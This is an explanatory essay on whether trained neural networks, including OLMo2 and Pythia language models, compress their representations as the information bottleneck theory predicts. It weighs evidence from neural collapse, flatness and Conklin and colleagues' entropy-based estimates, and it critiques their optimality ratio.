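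This shows that tight clusters aren't necessary for a low error rate, which is consistent with the theorem of Sakamoto and Sato that tight clusters around well-placed means are sufficient. A network can also classify well if its outputs vary in directions that don't cross the boundary. Han and colleagues argue that flatness, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss, matters more. When they penalised flat solutions throughout training, accuracy on new CIFAR10 images stayed at around 60%, compared with 78% at best, but it recovered when they removed the penalty partway through. They also prove that neural collapse leads to flatness, which would explain why clustering and good generalisation so often appear together. However, they note that encouraging extra flatness doesn't help much, so flatness isn't a complete explanation either.

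### Do trained layers end near the curve?

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared five layers with the bottleneck curve and found that they lay very close to it. This was partly inevitable, because the curve in their task is almost flat beyond 1 bit. Any layer that keeps nearly all the relevant information is close to the flat part, whatever its rate, and so is the raw input at 12 bits. The match between each layer's encoder and an optimal encoder is stronger evidence, but it holds only for binned outputs. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby also suggested that layers stop near the critical values of β because diffusion slows down there. They left this idea to later work, and it is much less appealing if diffusion doesn't drive compression.

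Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, make a similar claim about large language models. They mainly studied OLMo2, a family of models whose developers released checkpoints from throughout training. The input is the text up to and including the current token (a word or part of a word), and the target is the text that follows. The target extends beyond the next token because, during training, errors in predicting later tokens also affect the current token's vector.

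They estimate information in four steps:

1. Scale each token's vector in a layer to length 1 and compare it with 100 random directions.
2. Turn the similarities into 100 probabilities, with the highest for the closest directions.
3. Average these probabilities over all the tokens in 10,000 text samples and compute the entropy of the result.
4. Subtract the average entropy among tokens that share the same input label. This gives the rate, and using target labels instead gives the relevance.

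Whole passages almost never repeat, so the labels contain only one to four tokens on each side. Conklin and colleagues average the results over layers and divide them by the largest possible entropy.

In the model with 7 billion parameters, the relevance rose at first. As the training loss levelled off, the rate for single tokens slowly fell while the relevance stayed about the same. For longer labels, both fell. The model with 32 billion parameters followed a similar path, but the one with 1 billion drifted away from the supposed bound after the first phase. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, because in Pythia, an older family trained on far less text, the model with 1.4 billion parameters compressed while the one with 6.9 billion was still gaining information late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that the larger Pythia model needed more training.

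Their estimate is deliberately coarse. It uses 100 directions, so it can be at most 6.6 bits, and the highest final rate for single tokens in any model was 15% of that, or about 1 bit. The vectors surely contain more information than this about the current token. A fall in the estimate may therefore mean that the vectors' directions have become harder to tell apart, even if a later layer could still separate the vectors.

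The "bound" is a bigger problem, because it is the ceiling "relevance = rate" rather than the bottleneck curve. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this ceiling is generally looser. They computed the curve for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and found that it levelled off where expected. For larger vocabularies, they assumed that the curve was a straight line up to the expected levelling-off point. But the curve follows the ceiling only as far as the input and the target share something that each determines with certainty, and the following text is rarely that predictable. The ceiling also isn't a strict limit for shortened labels, because a vector can contain useful information from earlier words that the label leaves out.

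They measure a model's optimality as its relevance divided by its rate. In the eight-input example, this ratio can't exceed 0.5. It is 0.41 for the best summary at β = 4 and 0.20 for the minimal sufficient statistic, although both lie on the curve. The ratio favours summaries that keep less, and a higher ratio doesn't show that a model has moved closer to the curve.

The ratio may still be a useful statistic. Across 47 models from six families, its rank correlation with average performance on six benchmarks was 0.52. The correlation was −0.38 for the rate of single tokens and a statistically non-significant 0.08 for relevance. Information about which of two responses people preferred had a higher correlation than any of these, 0.76. The ratio didn't predict how well models followed precise instructions. Models in the same family share much of their design and training data, so the 47 models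 are not independent cases. Nobody has shown that raising the ratio improves a model. Benchmark scores measure ability rather than the generalisation gap, so these results don't test the 2017 claim directly.

### One level of detail or many?

If every classifier ended in full neural collapse, as the strongest version of the clustering account holds, the last hidden layer would have one point for each class. When labels are certain, this would be the minimal sufficient statistic and would sit at the corner of the bottleneck curve. But full collapse also puts the class means at equal distances from one another, so a dog would be no closer to a wolf than to a lorry. Han and colleagues note that a network which learns broad categories in this way can't recover finer ones later. Full collapse would therefore support minimal sufficiency as a description of one endpoint, but it would not be evidence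 for a graded series of abstractions.

With noisy targets, the generalisation bounds do depend on the level of detail. For the eight inputs, the minimal sufficient statistic has 1.6 bits of superfluous information and the predicted label has 0.61. The bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues therefore gives a better guarantee for the coarser summary, the predicted label, and this advantage matters most when data are scarce. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which four classes predicted better than two only with more than about 100 observations.

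Language is a promising place to look for graded abstraction, because the next word is uncertain and different contexts can allow similar continuations. A proper test would use an artificial language with known probabilities and few enough contexts to compute the exact information bottleneck curve. Researchers could then check whether a model's layers approach that curve and whether they group contexts as the best summaries do.
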